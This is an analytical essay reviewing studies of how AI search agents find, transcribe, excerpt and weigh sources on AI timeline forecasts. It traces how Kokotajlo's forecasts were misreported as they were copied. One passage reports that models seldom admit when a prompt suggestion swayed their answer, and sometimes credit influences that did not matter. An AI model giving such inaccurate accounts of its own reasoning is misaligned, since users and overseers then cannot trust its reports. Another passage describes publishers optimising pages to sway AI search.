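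Grossman and colleagues got a similar result from 11,500 queries to Google's search, AI Overviews and Gemini. On average, AI Overviews and ordinary search shared only 18% of their combined sources, and Gemini and ordinary search shared only 16%. The 1,000 most popular sites supplied the top result for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search* reports another study, of more than 4,600 queries, in which 53% of the sites that AI Overviews cited were not in Google's top ten results.

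On a sample of 100 queries, Grossman and colleagues found that Google and Bing had less in common with each other than Google had with either AI product. Much of the difference between Google and the AI products may therefore arise because any two search systems, with or without AI, will rank a very large web differently.

The studies are mostly consistent if we count the sites cited in a single answer separately from those cited across thousands of answers. Suppose an AI product answers 1,000 different questions and cites three new sites each time. It has cited 3,000 sites, and its Gini index is 0, but each reader has seen only three. If 1,000 people then ask it the same question about AGI and it cites the same three sites every time, those sites shape what all of them read. A Gini index calculated across all topics would barely reflect this concentration.

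Zhang and colleagues found that AI products cited an average of 4.3 pages from 3.4 sites per answer, compared with 10.3 pages from 7.3 sites on the first page of Google or Bing. But Grossman and colleagues, who used Gemini through its API with search switched on, got 9.7 sources per answer, slightly more than from ordinary search. In the earlier study, which used Gemini's website, 38% of Gemini's answers cited no sources.

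Citations are also a poor guide to what an agent received. In the donated conversations, Grok cited 1.8% of its search results, ChatGPT 13.3%, Claude 19.9% and DeepSeek 34.1%. In ChatGPT's answers, claims that rested on uncited results scored 3.33 out of 5 for factual accuracy, close to the 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation next to them. Claims that the researchers couldn't trace to any page scored 2.84.

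Amani and colleagues found that the sites agents cite are more popular than the average site in their search results. Other studies found that AI search cites more obscure sites than Google does. These findings are also compatible, because an agent can pick the better-known sites from a list that is already more obscure than Google's.

The number of domains in a feed is a poor measure of how many people the feed represents. YouTube counts as one domain but has millions of speakers, and twenty news sites may all repeat one forecast. An audit of AI timelines would need to count forecasters, which none of these studies tried to do.

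A variety of sites doesn't guarantee a variety of content. The Decoder reports that, for ambiguous queries, Google's ordinary results covered 60% of the possible subtopics, AI Overviews 51%, and GPT-4o with optional search 47%. "AGI" has several meanings, so an agent with narrower coverage may find forecasts for only one or two of them. On the debate questions that Grossman and colleagues asked, a third of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, even though their sources overlapped with ordinary search more than on any other type of query. One-sided answers therefore don't seem to require unusual sources.

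AI search also tends to cite newer pages than Google does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, asked for rankings of consumer electronics and found that the median page Claude cited was 62 days old, compared with 130 days for Google's results. For cars, the figures were 148 and 493 days. The researchers could date only some of the pages, particularly for Google, and product reviews go out of date faster than most writing. If the preference extends to searches about AI timelines, it would help agents keep up with new evidence, but it would also add to the advantage that newly changed forecasts already have over unchanged ones.

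### What comes first and what the agent opens

The order of results can matter even when their content stays the same. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a first page with three short documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. They put the document supporting the right answer first in half the runs and the one supporting the wrong answer first in the other half. The agents could make three tool calls, counting both searches and pages opened.

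Putting the wrong document first made agents give the wrong answer more often. The increase was 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, 26 for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models. When the models were given the full text of all the evidence and no search tool, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. That version included more evidence than the three results on the first page, so it didn't test order alone. It still suggests that much of the harm comes from agents reading too little before they answer.

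The agents' choices of which documents to open support this, at least for some models. When the wrong document was listed first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 runs and never answered wrongly in those. In the other 142, it was wrong 43% of the time. But MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. In the experiment with users' guesses, instructing agents to look for evidence against their leading answer also had mixed results. It raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5 points, even though MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing documents.

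These documents were one or two sentences long, with nine-word snippets, and a limit of three tool calls is tight. An agent researching AI timelines can usually read more, but it may still face the same choice when a snippet with a 2030 forecast appears above one with a 2050 forecast and it has no obvious reason to open both.

Several models often declined to choose between the two documents, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which declined in about two thirds of runs. The experiment had a right answer, so declining counted as a failure. On a contested question like AI timelines, it would be better to report the conflict.

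### Pages written for AI search

Publishers have long adjusted their pages to rank higher on Google. Some now do the same for AI search, and companies sell this service under the name generative engine optimisation. Grossman and colleagues write that its effectiveness is contested, with some studies showing potential and at least one disputing it.

Zhang and colleagues compared 10,000 pages that appeared only in AI search with 10,000 that appeared only in ordinary search, and found small differences. The pages from AI search were easier to read and had slightly more structured layouts, and their sites tended to link to more outside sources. The comparison doesn't show that rewriting a page would make an agent find it, because AI products may favour types of site that happen to be written more plainly.

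AI search results change from run to run, which makes it hard to measure what affects them. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query through Gemini twice, fewer than half of all the sources it returned appeared both times. If a publisher rewrites a page and Gemini then cites it, one or two checks are weak evidence that the rewrite was the reason.

Optimisation may work best on subjects that appear least in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank products and businesses using search snippets, then shuffled the snippets. Well-known names moved an average of 2.3 places in the ranking, and little-known ones moved 4.2. For the well-known names, the model seemed to rely more on its training, and about 16% of the names in its rankings appeared in none of the snippets. By analogy, a rewritten page might change an agent's description of a little-known forecaster quite a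 lot but have little effect on its description of Metaculus.

Nobody appears to have tested optimisation on pages about AI timelines. If it works there, it would favour organisations that can pay for it. It would also favour forecasts that fit in one clear sentence near the top of a page over long essays that give no date because they argue that the idea of AGI is confused.

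## What happens to a forecast in transcripts, excerpts and copies

Many forecasters give their fullest account of AI timelines in long interviews. Before an agent can read one, software has to transcribe the recording, identify the speakers and split the text into passages. An agent may also read another writer's summary instead of the transcript.

Suppose a podcast host asks, "So, AGI by 2030?" and the guest says, "I don't think so, not if you mean AI that can do any remote job. Maybe 30%." To report this forecast correctly, an agent needs the guest's name, the word "don't", the definition of AGI, the probability and the date of the recording. It also needs the host's question, because the guest never mentions the year.

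### Words and speakers

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognition systems. In its March 2026 results, the best system on long recordings, ElevenLabs Scribe v2, had an average error rate of 7.3%. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, which anyone can download, had 11.2%. The best result on clips under 30 seconds was 5.4%. The long recordings were company earnings calls, talks and research interviews, so the error rate for a podcast could be higher or lower.

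A two-hour interview at 150 words a minute has 18,000 words, so an error rate of 7.3% means about 1,300 errors. Most will be harmless, but the error rate counts every word equally. If the software drops "don't" from the guest's reply, the forecast reverses but the transcript's score barely changes. Mishearing "thirty" as "thirteen" also counts as one error. The leaderboard ignores punctuation, so the score would not change at all if the host's question "So, AGI by 2030?" were transcribed as a statement.

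The guest's forecast depends on about five words: "AGI", "2030", "don't", "remote" and "30%". If each independently had a 7.3% chance of being transcribed wrongly, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.927⁵, or about 32%. That is probably too high for a real interview, because the error rate includes added words, mistakes tend to cluster where people talk over each other, and guests often repeat their main points.

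Assigning words to speakers is a separate task called diarization. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) cites an error rate of 10–20% from other work for spontaneous conversation with overlapping speech. Hesitations, overlaps and frequent changes of speaker make the task harder, according to *CASPER* (2025), a collection of unscripted conversations.

Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested five commercial services, two open systems and their own product on recordings of office meetings and dinner parties. They scored words and speakers together, and each system had to recognise the same person across recordings. Their own product had the lowest average error rate, 47%, and the next best system had 55%. These rates are high partly because a word credited to the wrong person usually counts twice, as missing for one speaker and added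 for another. The recordings also came from a single distant microphone, and about 30% of the speech in the office meetings overlapped. Two podcast speakers with a microphone each should be much easier to tell apart.

A standing feed that follows a forecaster across several podcasts has to recognise one voice in many recordings. Vispute and colleagues point out that naming the wrong speaker can do more damage than missing a word, because it can attach a claim to somebody who never made it. In the November 2026 debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a transcript with every word correct but the two names swapped would attribute to Erdil the forecast of a better than even chance of AI that beats experts before 2029, and to Kokotajlo a median of 2040 for full automation.

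Some podcasts publish transcripts that make it easy to check for such errors. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) gives the speaker's full name and the time at the start of each turn, so a reader who doubts a line can find it in the recording.

### Cutting the text into passages

Search services often split a long text into passages of a few hundred words and return the ones that best match the query. If a service cuts a transcript every 300 words, and a guest states a condition 60 words before giving a date, the chance that a cut separates them is 60/300, or 20%. If the guest defined AGI thousands of words earlier, the definition and the date will end up in different passages.

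Overlapping passages only help keep nearby statements together. If each passage repeats the last 100 words of the one before, a condition and a date 60 words apart will appear together in at least one passage, but a definition from an hour earlier will still be missing.

Choosing a passage can cause another error. In the invented interview, the guest's answer contains neither "AGI" nor "2030", so a search for "AGI 2030" that matches words would favour the host's question. If the passage ends just after that question, the agent gets the question without the answer.

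An excerpt from a written forecast can also leave out who made the forecast and which milestone it is for. *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a long post from AI Futures Project, the research group where Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, work on forecasts. It defines its milestones in one section and gives the two men's views later, under the headings "Eli" and "Daniel", both written in the first person. One paragraph gives Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding, with a "50th percentile" of 2032.5, but names neither him nor the milestone. An agent that received only this paragraph while researching Kokotajlo's view of AGI could easily get both the person and the milestone wrong.

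Text-only copies can also lose forecasts that appear in charts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) puts Kokotajlo's median for automated coding at November 2027, but that date appears in a chart and its description. One text-only copy of this AI Futures Project post has "(link)" in place of the chart. An agent reading that copy would learn that the group's timelines "got slightly shorter" but not Kokotajlo's new date.

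### A January forecast in October

On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The article dates the change to January but presents it as current ("Now he's moved it"). By October, the AI Futures Project had published two newer forecasts, both of which moved the date earlier.

The project forecasts several milestones. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

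Kokotajlo's earlier AGI dates are in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project wrote in January 2026 to correct news reports. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, moved the AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's at about mid-2029. The newest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

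| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | Median 2028 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Median December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Median about mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | Chart only |
| November 2026 | – | 35–65% before 2028 (range for all the authors) |

Voss's headline gives 2034 as the date for AGI, but the article says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence around then. The date probably wasn't Kokotajlo's. By default, the project's website originally showed results based on Lifland's assumptions, and according to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers mistook those results for Kokotajlo's view.

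The starting point of 2027 was wrong too. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were later, which can happen when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Comparing that year with a new median exaggerates the change. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2028 to December 2030, less than three years, while the article implies seven.

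If someone asked an agent the next day when Kokotajlo expects AGI, and the agent read only this article, it would answer that he had recently pushed his forecast back to 2034. But his April forecast was about five years earlier than that, and his latest changes had all been towards earlier dates. Checking publication dates wouldn't help, because the article is newer than the August update. An agent that preferred recent pages, as AI search tends to, might choose the article over the project's own post.

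Some of these errors were already circulating in January. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, syndicated from *The Guardian*, correctly described 2027 as a "most likely" guess. It put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. It also quoted a post by Kokotajlo on X that said progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, but ended the quotation before his date and hedge, "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In October, Voss quoted only "somewhat slower", next to the 2034 date.

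Other versions of the January story differ again. Readers who reach the Irish Examiner paywall learn that Kokotajlo has "rolled back his timeline" but don't see the new dates. The subheading of TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gives 2030. All three versions are based on one forecast, but an agent that found them might conclude that Kokotajlo had changed his mind twice in a week, or that three sources agreed on a delay.

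The April update also reached readers in altered form. Smith's *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, an item labelled as AI-generated, refers to AGI in its headline, but its text is about automating software engineering. The headline is defensible because the project moved both forecasts by about the same amount. But an agent that took the coding date of mid-2028 as the AGI date would put the project's AGI forecast about a year too early.

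In November, one essay shifted a forecast the other way. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) correctly reports the project's 35–65% chance of AI that matches top experts by the end of 2027. Its next sentence begins, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." That sentence drops the probability, even though a 35% chance means the event probably won't happen, and replaces the milestone with a more demanding one. It is also easier to quote. Copying therefore doesn't always shift forecasts in the same direction, and a few cases chosen because something went wrong can't show which direction is more common.

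Even the project's own wording has changed. In August it said that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and admitted that it had not made this clear before. An agent that attributes the whole change between April and August to new evidence may be comparing forecasts that rest on slightly different assumptions.

### Copies in place of originals

An agent could avoid most of these errors by tracing the story back to the project's own posts. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of a similar skill, which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran in February 2025 and published that March. The researchers took one excerpt from each of ten articles by each of 20 news publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, 1,600 queries in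 all. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

Some tools cited a copy of the right article instead of the original. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, but Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of three of the ten *Tribune* articles, and the free version cited an unofficial copy of another. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article whose publisher blocked ChatGPT's crawler. ChatGPT also correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, even though the newspaper's owner has a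 licensing deal with OpenAI.

The study gives examples of tools citing copies but no overall rate. Its error rates are a poor guide to current agents because the researchers ran each query once and the tools are now old. The finding about copies has held up better, since models in Bridgman and Owen's 2026 audit of Canadian news still found most paywalled stories through other outlets.

An accurate copy of a forecast can go out of date in a way that a report of a settled event, such as an election result, does not, because the forecaster may later change the forecast. The AI Futures Project later added a note at the top of its January correction pointing readers to the April update, but earlier copies of the post lack that note. If a search service stored the page before April and never fetched it again, an agent could look up the original source there, read it carefully and still report an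 old forecast as current.

### What a long text preserves

Long transcripts and posts keep the reasoning that headlines leave out, which can help an agent notice when a forecast is out of date. In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He wrote that he didn't fully trust the model behind the forecast, and that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates. He planned to revisit the forecast in "a month or three" and expected to move it earlier. He also listed the evidence that would change his mind, such as benchmark trends continuing at their current pace.

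The April update cited continued rapid progress on a coding benchmark as one of its main reasons for moving the forecast earlier. An agent that had read the December post would therefore have had good reason in October to look for a newer forecast and expect an earlier date. The syndicated January story doesn't mention that Kokotajlo planned to revise the forecast or which way he expected to move it.

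The surrounding discussion can also expose transcription errors. If the invented guest's "I don't think so" becomes "I think so", the words "not if you mean" and "Maybe 30%" no longer fit, and an attentive agent could notice the error. A headline with "AGI" in place of "superintelligence" contains no such clue. So a two-hour transcript with a thousand small errors is probably a better source for a forecast than a short, well-edited article about it.

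That advantage depends on how much of the transcript the agent reads. The whole interview may be 20 times as long as the article, and a service that charges by length will charge more for it. If the agent saves money by reading only the best-matching passage, it still gets the transcription errors but loses most of the context that would have helped it catch them.

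## How the model weighs the sources it is given

Agents that receive the same documents about AI timelines can give different dates. Suppose three agents each get a newspaper report that a forecaster expects AGI in 2034 and a newer blog post in which the same forecaster says 2029. One might follow the newspaper because of its name, another might follow the blog post because it is newer, and the third might report both dates. The order of the documents, their wording and what the model learned in training can also affect the answer.

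### The same story under different names

The most direct evidence on source names comes from *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models from six companies. In one experiment, a model saw two news stories with the same meaning, each labelled with a different outlet, and had to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. The researchers varied the outlets and controlled for the order, so a model that judged only the content would have picked each outlet about half the time. The larger models mostly had clear favourites and ranked the outlets similarly, while smaller models had weaker preferences.

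The researchers then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects coverage of each event from the left, centre and right. For each event, the model read three articles, chose one and explained its choice. The researchers hid the outlets' names in some runs, showed them in some and swapped them in others, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might carry a left-leaning outlet's name.

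Showing the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose, and swapping the names changed the choices again. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and still tended to choose articles labelled with those outlets' names when the articles came from right-leaning outlets. Much of the models' apparent preference for left-leaning content was a preference for the outlets, which someone who looked only at the chosen articles might have missed.

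In another version, telling the models not to favour any news source did little, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. But models followed instructions about what to look for. In a shopping task, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time by default and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. On a question about AI timelines, "use the forecaster's most recent statement" may therefore work better than "don't be biased", though nobody appears to have tested this.

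Khan and colleagues don't know where the preferences come from. They counted how often outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, but the counts didn't explain the rankings. For example, Fox News appeared often but ranked low. Later training seems to matter, because two models built on the same version of Llama but trained differently afterward had markedly different preferences. Two agents could therefore disagree about a source even if their models began with the same training data.

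Citations show a similar lean. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, compared models' citations of 2024 political news with the results of ordinary retrieval systems and found that the models cited left-leaning outlets notably more often. Controlled experiments traced this to the outlets rather than the articles' content. The models struggled to infer an article's leaning from its text, but could identify an outlet's leaning almost perfectly from its name.

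*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) gives weaker support. Among ten listed outlets, ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN. But 62.5% of Claude's citations and 99.4% of Gemini's were to sources outside the list, so the result leaves out most of what those two models cited.

Of these findings, the effect of the publisher's name is the most likely to carry over to AI timelines, where the same forecast could have more influence under one name than under another.

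### Whether newer models do the same

Khan and colleagues tested models that were small or are now old. The larger models had stronger preferences, which suggests that today's much larger models could have even stronger ones, but changes in training may have reduced them. No published study appears to have repeated the outlet swaps on the leading models of late 2026.

The nearest test on somewhat newer models is reassuring. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, and so did GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comments were either unlabelled or labelled as written by a human, an AI or some mixture of the two. People gave the fallacious comments an average of 3.35 out of 5 when they were labelled "human" and 2.40 when they had no label. The models' ratings didn't differ significantly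 between any two labels. However, "human" is a much vaguer label than "Reuters", and a reader can spot a fallacy without knowing anything about its author.

A source label can also change how a model rates an answer without changing whether the model corrects it. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave models a proposed answer and varied its stated author. Across 40 model versions, the same text scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt credited it to the model itself than when it credited another model. But when the proposed answer was wrong, all 34 versions in a matched test corrected it every time under either label. The models could work out the right answers to those questions themselves, which they can't do for a question about the date of AGI.

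Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, found a much larger effect in seven small models that can read images. They showed the models screenshots of news articles and varied the outlet's name and the quality of the sourcing. In their main model, the name had about 1.8 times as much effect on judged credibility as the sourcing did. A badly sourced article under a respected name was still judged credible, while a well-sourced one under a distrusted name was not. Relying on the name is partly reasonable here, because the main prompt asked whether the page was "a credible, trustworthy news source", and an outlet's name is fair evidence about that.

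A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the effect by 89%. This seems to conflict with the AllSides experiment, where an instruction failed. The wording may explain the difference, since this instruction told the model what to rely on instead of the outlet. The tasks and models also differed, so it is hard to be sure.

In the main model, the author's name had less than a tenth of the effect of the sourcing, and it had less effect than the sourcing in all seven models. If agents read forecasts the same way, they could overlook who made a forecast, which is the most useful clue to its quality and matters much more than which site published it. A byline that the model recognises might have more effect.

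Users can't reliably discover these influences by asking the model. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models acknowledge a suggestion in the prompt that has influenced their answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% of cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited the suggestion in 23% of cases where it had made no difference. Asking a model which sources it generally trusts is also unreliable. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 open models, and the stated preference was significantly opposed to the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

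### When the documents disagree

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) helped establish research on which documents persuade models. They collected web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then showed a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", without naming the sites, and asked it to answer the question. Each passage was paired with several opposing ones, and its win rate was the share of those pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

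Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a line saying the text was about the question raised a passage's win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral didn't help. A page headed "When will AGI arrive?" might therefore beat a better-argued essay on computing power that never mentions AGI. The models tested were early ones, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, so current agents may be harder to sway this way.

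Earlier studies reviewed by Schuster and colleagues found that models also favour passages that agree with what they learned in training. A model trained before the mathematics results of 2026 might therefore give too little weight to forecasts that respond to them. Schuster and colleagues also note that models prefer text written by language models, which could give an AI-generated summary of a forecast more weight relative to the original.

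Schuster and colleagues found that most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Repetition could overturn this order, as the copied tables described earlier showed. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually picked a side, although nothing in the documents showed which side was right.

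The order of the documents also affects the model's answers, though the size of the effect varies widely. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), reversing the order of two conflicting documents changed the answers to an average of 18.6% of biomedical questions, and from 11.4% to 25.2% depending on the model. Satla and Nagaraj reordered answer options instead of documents, and compared the changes with those from repeating the same prompt. Reordering changed about 17 more answers per 100 than repetition did in one group of ten model versions, but the difference was close to zero in another group of thirteen. The groups also used different settings, so the comparison can't show why one was steadier.

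*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreements by cause. Each of the first three kinds has a right answer.

| Cause of the conflict | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from different dates | 68.0% correct | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Misinformation | 61.5% | 54.6% | 38.6% |
| A faulty step in the reasoning | 43.6% | 44.3% | 42.4% |

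The first row is the most relevant to old forecasts that still circulate. The models got about a third of these questions wrong, even though they often had explicit dates to go by. All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

For conflicts between points of view, the researchers measured how evenly an answer drew on the documents, on a scale from 0 (equal use) to 100 (one document supplied everything). The three models scored between 29.8 and 33.9. With two documents, a score of 30 would mean a 65% to 35% split. Models tended to favour earlier documents. The measure agreed only moderately with human judges, but about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

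An agent could reasonably handle different kinds of conflict between sources in different ways. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that picks the best source when documents disagree about a fact, prioritizes the latest when they come from different dates, and presents every view with its source when they disagree about an opinion. One question about AI timelines can involve all three kinds of conflict. Whether Kokotajlo gave a particular date in April is a matter of fact, and his current forecast is his latest one. When AGI will arrive is still a matter of opinion, and an agent that treats it like the other two will present only one view.

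Some grading schemes could encourage that mistake. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions that reward an agent for naming the source it relies on and giving a good reason. The instructions also rank direct confirmation of a claim above predictions. This works for a drug approval, which an official letter can confirm. For the date of AGI there are only predictions, so the agent would have to choose between them by authority or age, or decline to choose.

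### What happens to "maybe"

An agent can also weigh its sources fairly and then write an answer that sounds more certain than the sources. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search queries to five systems: GPT-4o-mini with web search, GPT-4o-mini without it, Google's AI Overviews, ordinary Google search, and Perplexity's search with a Grok model.

GPT-4o-mini took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopaedias and other reference works and only 0.1% from social media and forums. AI Overviews took about 10% from reference works and 8.5% from social media and forums. When AI Overviews cited social media or a forum, its answer drew much less on that page than on the other pages it cited. A forecast posted on a forum could therefore appear among the links but have little effect on the answer.

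Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's words without search and 1.5% with it, a fall of 40%. In AI Overviews the share was 1.0%, which is 60% lower than GPT-4o-mini without search, but some of that gap may be house style because the products come from different companies. Words of certainty, such as "always" and "never", also became rarer but fell less, so their number per 100 tentative words rose from 39 without search to 49 in both GPT-4o-mini with search and AI Overviews.

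Fewer hedges can be an improvement. The queries came from a collection of Google searches made around 2018, and a search can answer many such questions, which makes hedging unnecessary once the model has found the answer. The study doesn't establish that search caused the change, or that it also happens on contested questions. But Kale's finding that search made models more overconfident on factual questions gives some reason to worry.

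An agent that drops the hedge from a forecast changes the claim and can make it much less accurate, even if it keeps the same date. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2032, and an agent writes that AGI "will arrive by 2032". If the forecaster's probability is right, the original forecast has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The agent's version treats the probability as 100%, so its expected squared error is 0.4 × 1² = 0.40, because it has a 40% chance of being completely wrong.

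Dropping hedges can also make compatible sources seem to disagree. One source might give AGI a 30% chance by 2030, and another might say it probably won't arrive before 2045. Someone could hold both views, for example by putting 30% on the years to 2030, 10% on 2031 to 2044, and 60% on later or never. Without the hedges, the claims become "AGI by 2030" and "no AGI before 2045", which can't both be true, so the agent may choose between them.

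Counting words can't detect all of this. An answer that replaces "perhaps" with "a 30% chance" contains fewer tentative words but is more informative. Huang and colleagues also found that answers drew more heavily on sources that used words of certainty or explained causes. If that holds for AI timelines, an essay that declares a date will contribute more than one that explains why its author is unsure. But Wan and colleagues had found that making a passage sound more confident didn't help it win, so models may draw more on assertive prose because it is easier to summarise, rather than because it is more convincing.

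### When reputation is a good guide

Preferring reputable sources is often sensible. Suppose two outlets contradict each other on a yes-or-no question where both answers initially seem equally likely. One outlet is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. The chance that the first is right this time is (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 86%, so a model that ignored the outlets' names would lose useful evidence.

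Khan and colleagues decline to call the preferences good or bad, noting that a preference could help people find high-quality sources in one setting and stop them discovering new ones in another. Some of the preferences in their experiments were clearly reasonable. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Liao and Cao's main model ranked eight outlets in close agreement with professional ratings (a correlation of 0.88), although it rated the *Daily Mail* too highly. Schuster and colleagues say that trust in institutions is generally good, but warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that an individual from a marginalised group is sometimes more credible than the official view.

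The argument from track records is much weaker for AGI. A newspaper earns its reputation by reporting events accurately, and quoting a forecast accurately doesn't make the forecast more likely to come true. No source has a record of predicting when AGI arrives, so the 90% and 60% in the example have no equivalent here. The closest substitute is a record of predicting nearer AI milestones, which an outlet's name doesn't reveal.

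The usual preference for newspapers over social media can mislead an agent even when it is only reporting what a forecaster thinks. The newspaper story that quoted Kokotajlo's January post on X left out the date he gave, so an agent with that preference would have favoured the less complete source. Schuster and colleagues used invented usernames, so a model that recognised Kokotajlo's account might have done better. But models don't always recognise a source by its account. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its name, but in 53% when given its X handle.

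Schuster and colleagues mention an exception to their ranking. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. That choice was fairly easy because Oppenheimer was both famous and an expert on the subject. On AI timelines, the reputable outlet, the subject expert and the best forecaster may be three different parties. AI researchers know how the systems work, but by Todd's scoring, company leaders, who also have money at stake, forecast recent AI progress most accurately. Whether an agent gave most weight to the researchers or the company leaders would depend on whether it looked for expertise in AI or recent accuracy.

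Many AI forecasts also appear on personal blogs and forums, which are neither clearly reliable nor clearly unreliable. These may be the hardest sources for models to judge. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested agents on simulated websites with different levels of credibility. In pilot experiments, models struggled to distinguish the middle level from the high and low ones, so the researchers left it out of the main test.

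### From the answer to the reader

How much this matters depends on whether readers change their minds. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that people moved towards the bias of the model they talked to, whatever their own party. But using AI to learn about politics isn't harmful in itself. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people, in which people learned about as much from chatbots as from their own searches.

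A more recent experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), tested how AI search affects attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly assigned participants to search results that favoured or opposed the system, and to an AI with a neutral or flattering tone. The slant of the results had a strong effect on attitudes, and flattery had a smaller one. Perhaps surprisingly, people who already trusted AI were less susceptible to the slant. People who already knew something about the voting system were less affected by both the slant and the flattery. A student who asks an agent about AGI before choosing a law degree may have read nothing else on the subject, and so may be more easily swayed.

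## How feeds concentrate on a few outlets and reinforce themselves

A feed can include hundreds of outlets and still take most of its material from a handful. Researchers found this in search engines and news apps well before agents began reading the news, and their findings give a baseline for judging agents. A standing feed may also become more concentrated over time if the sources an agent uses today affect which ones it receives tomorrow.

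### News feeds for people

In 2017, many Google searches returned a Top Stories box with links to three news articles. For *Search as News Curator* (2019), Trielli and Diakopoulos picked 188 search terms about serious news and recorded the box for each one every minute for 24 hours. Over a month they logged about 927,000 appearances of 6,302 articles from 678 outlets. CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* accounted for 23.0% of the appearances, and the top 20 outlets for 52.1%.

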